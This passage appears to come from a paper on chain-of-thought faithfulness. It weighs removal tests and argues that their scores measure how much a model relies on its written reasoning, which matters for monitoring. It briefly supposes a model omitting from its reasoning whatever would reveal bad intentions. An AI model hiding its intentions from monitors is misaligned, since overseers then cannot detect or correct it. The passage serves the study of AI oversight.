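Defenders of removal tests can reply that the scores should depend on accuracy. If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning wasn't necessary for that answer. Lanham and colleagues claim little more than this when they say that, in such cases, there is no strong reason to believe the reasoning is faithful. They also say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful.

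If the score is read as a measure of reliance, its correlation with accuracy is a real finding that more accurate models depend less on what they write, on these benchmarks. This matters to anyone who wants to catch a model's bad intentions by reading its reasoning. If the model can do a task without writing anything down, it can also leave out whatever would reveal those intentions. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evaluations suggesting that written reasoning may be a reliable guide only on tasks that a model can't do without it.

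The reply doesn't support the claim that smaller models are more faithful. A small model that needs its reasoning for easy questions may rely on it no more than a large model does for hard ones. Lanham and colleagues' results on addition problems support this, since at any given model size the answers changed more often on harder sums. A developer deciding whether to monitor a model's reasoning needs that model's score on tasks as hard as those it will do, because a low score on easy benchmarks is weak evidence of how much it relies on its reasoning in harder tasks.
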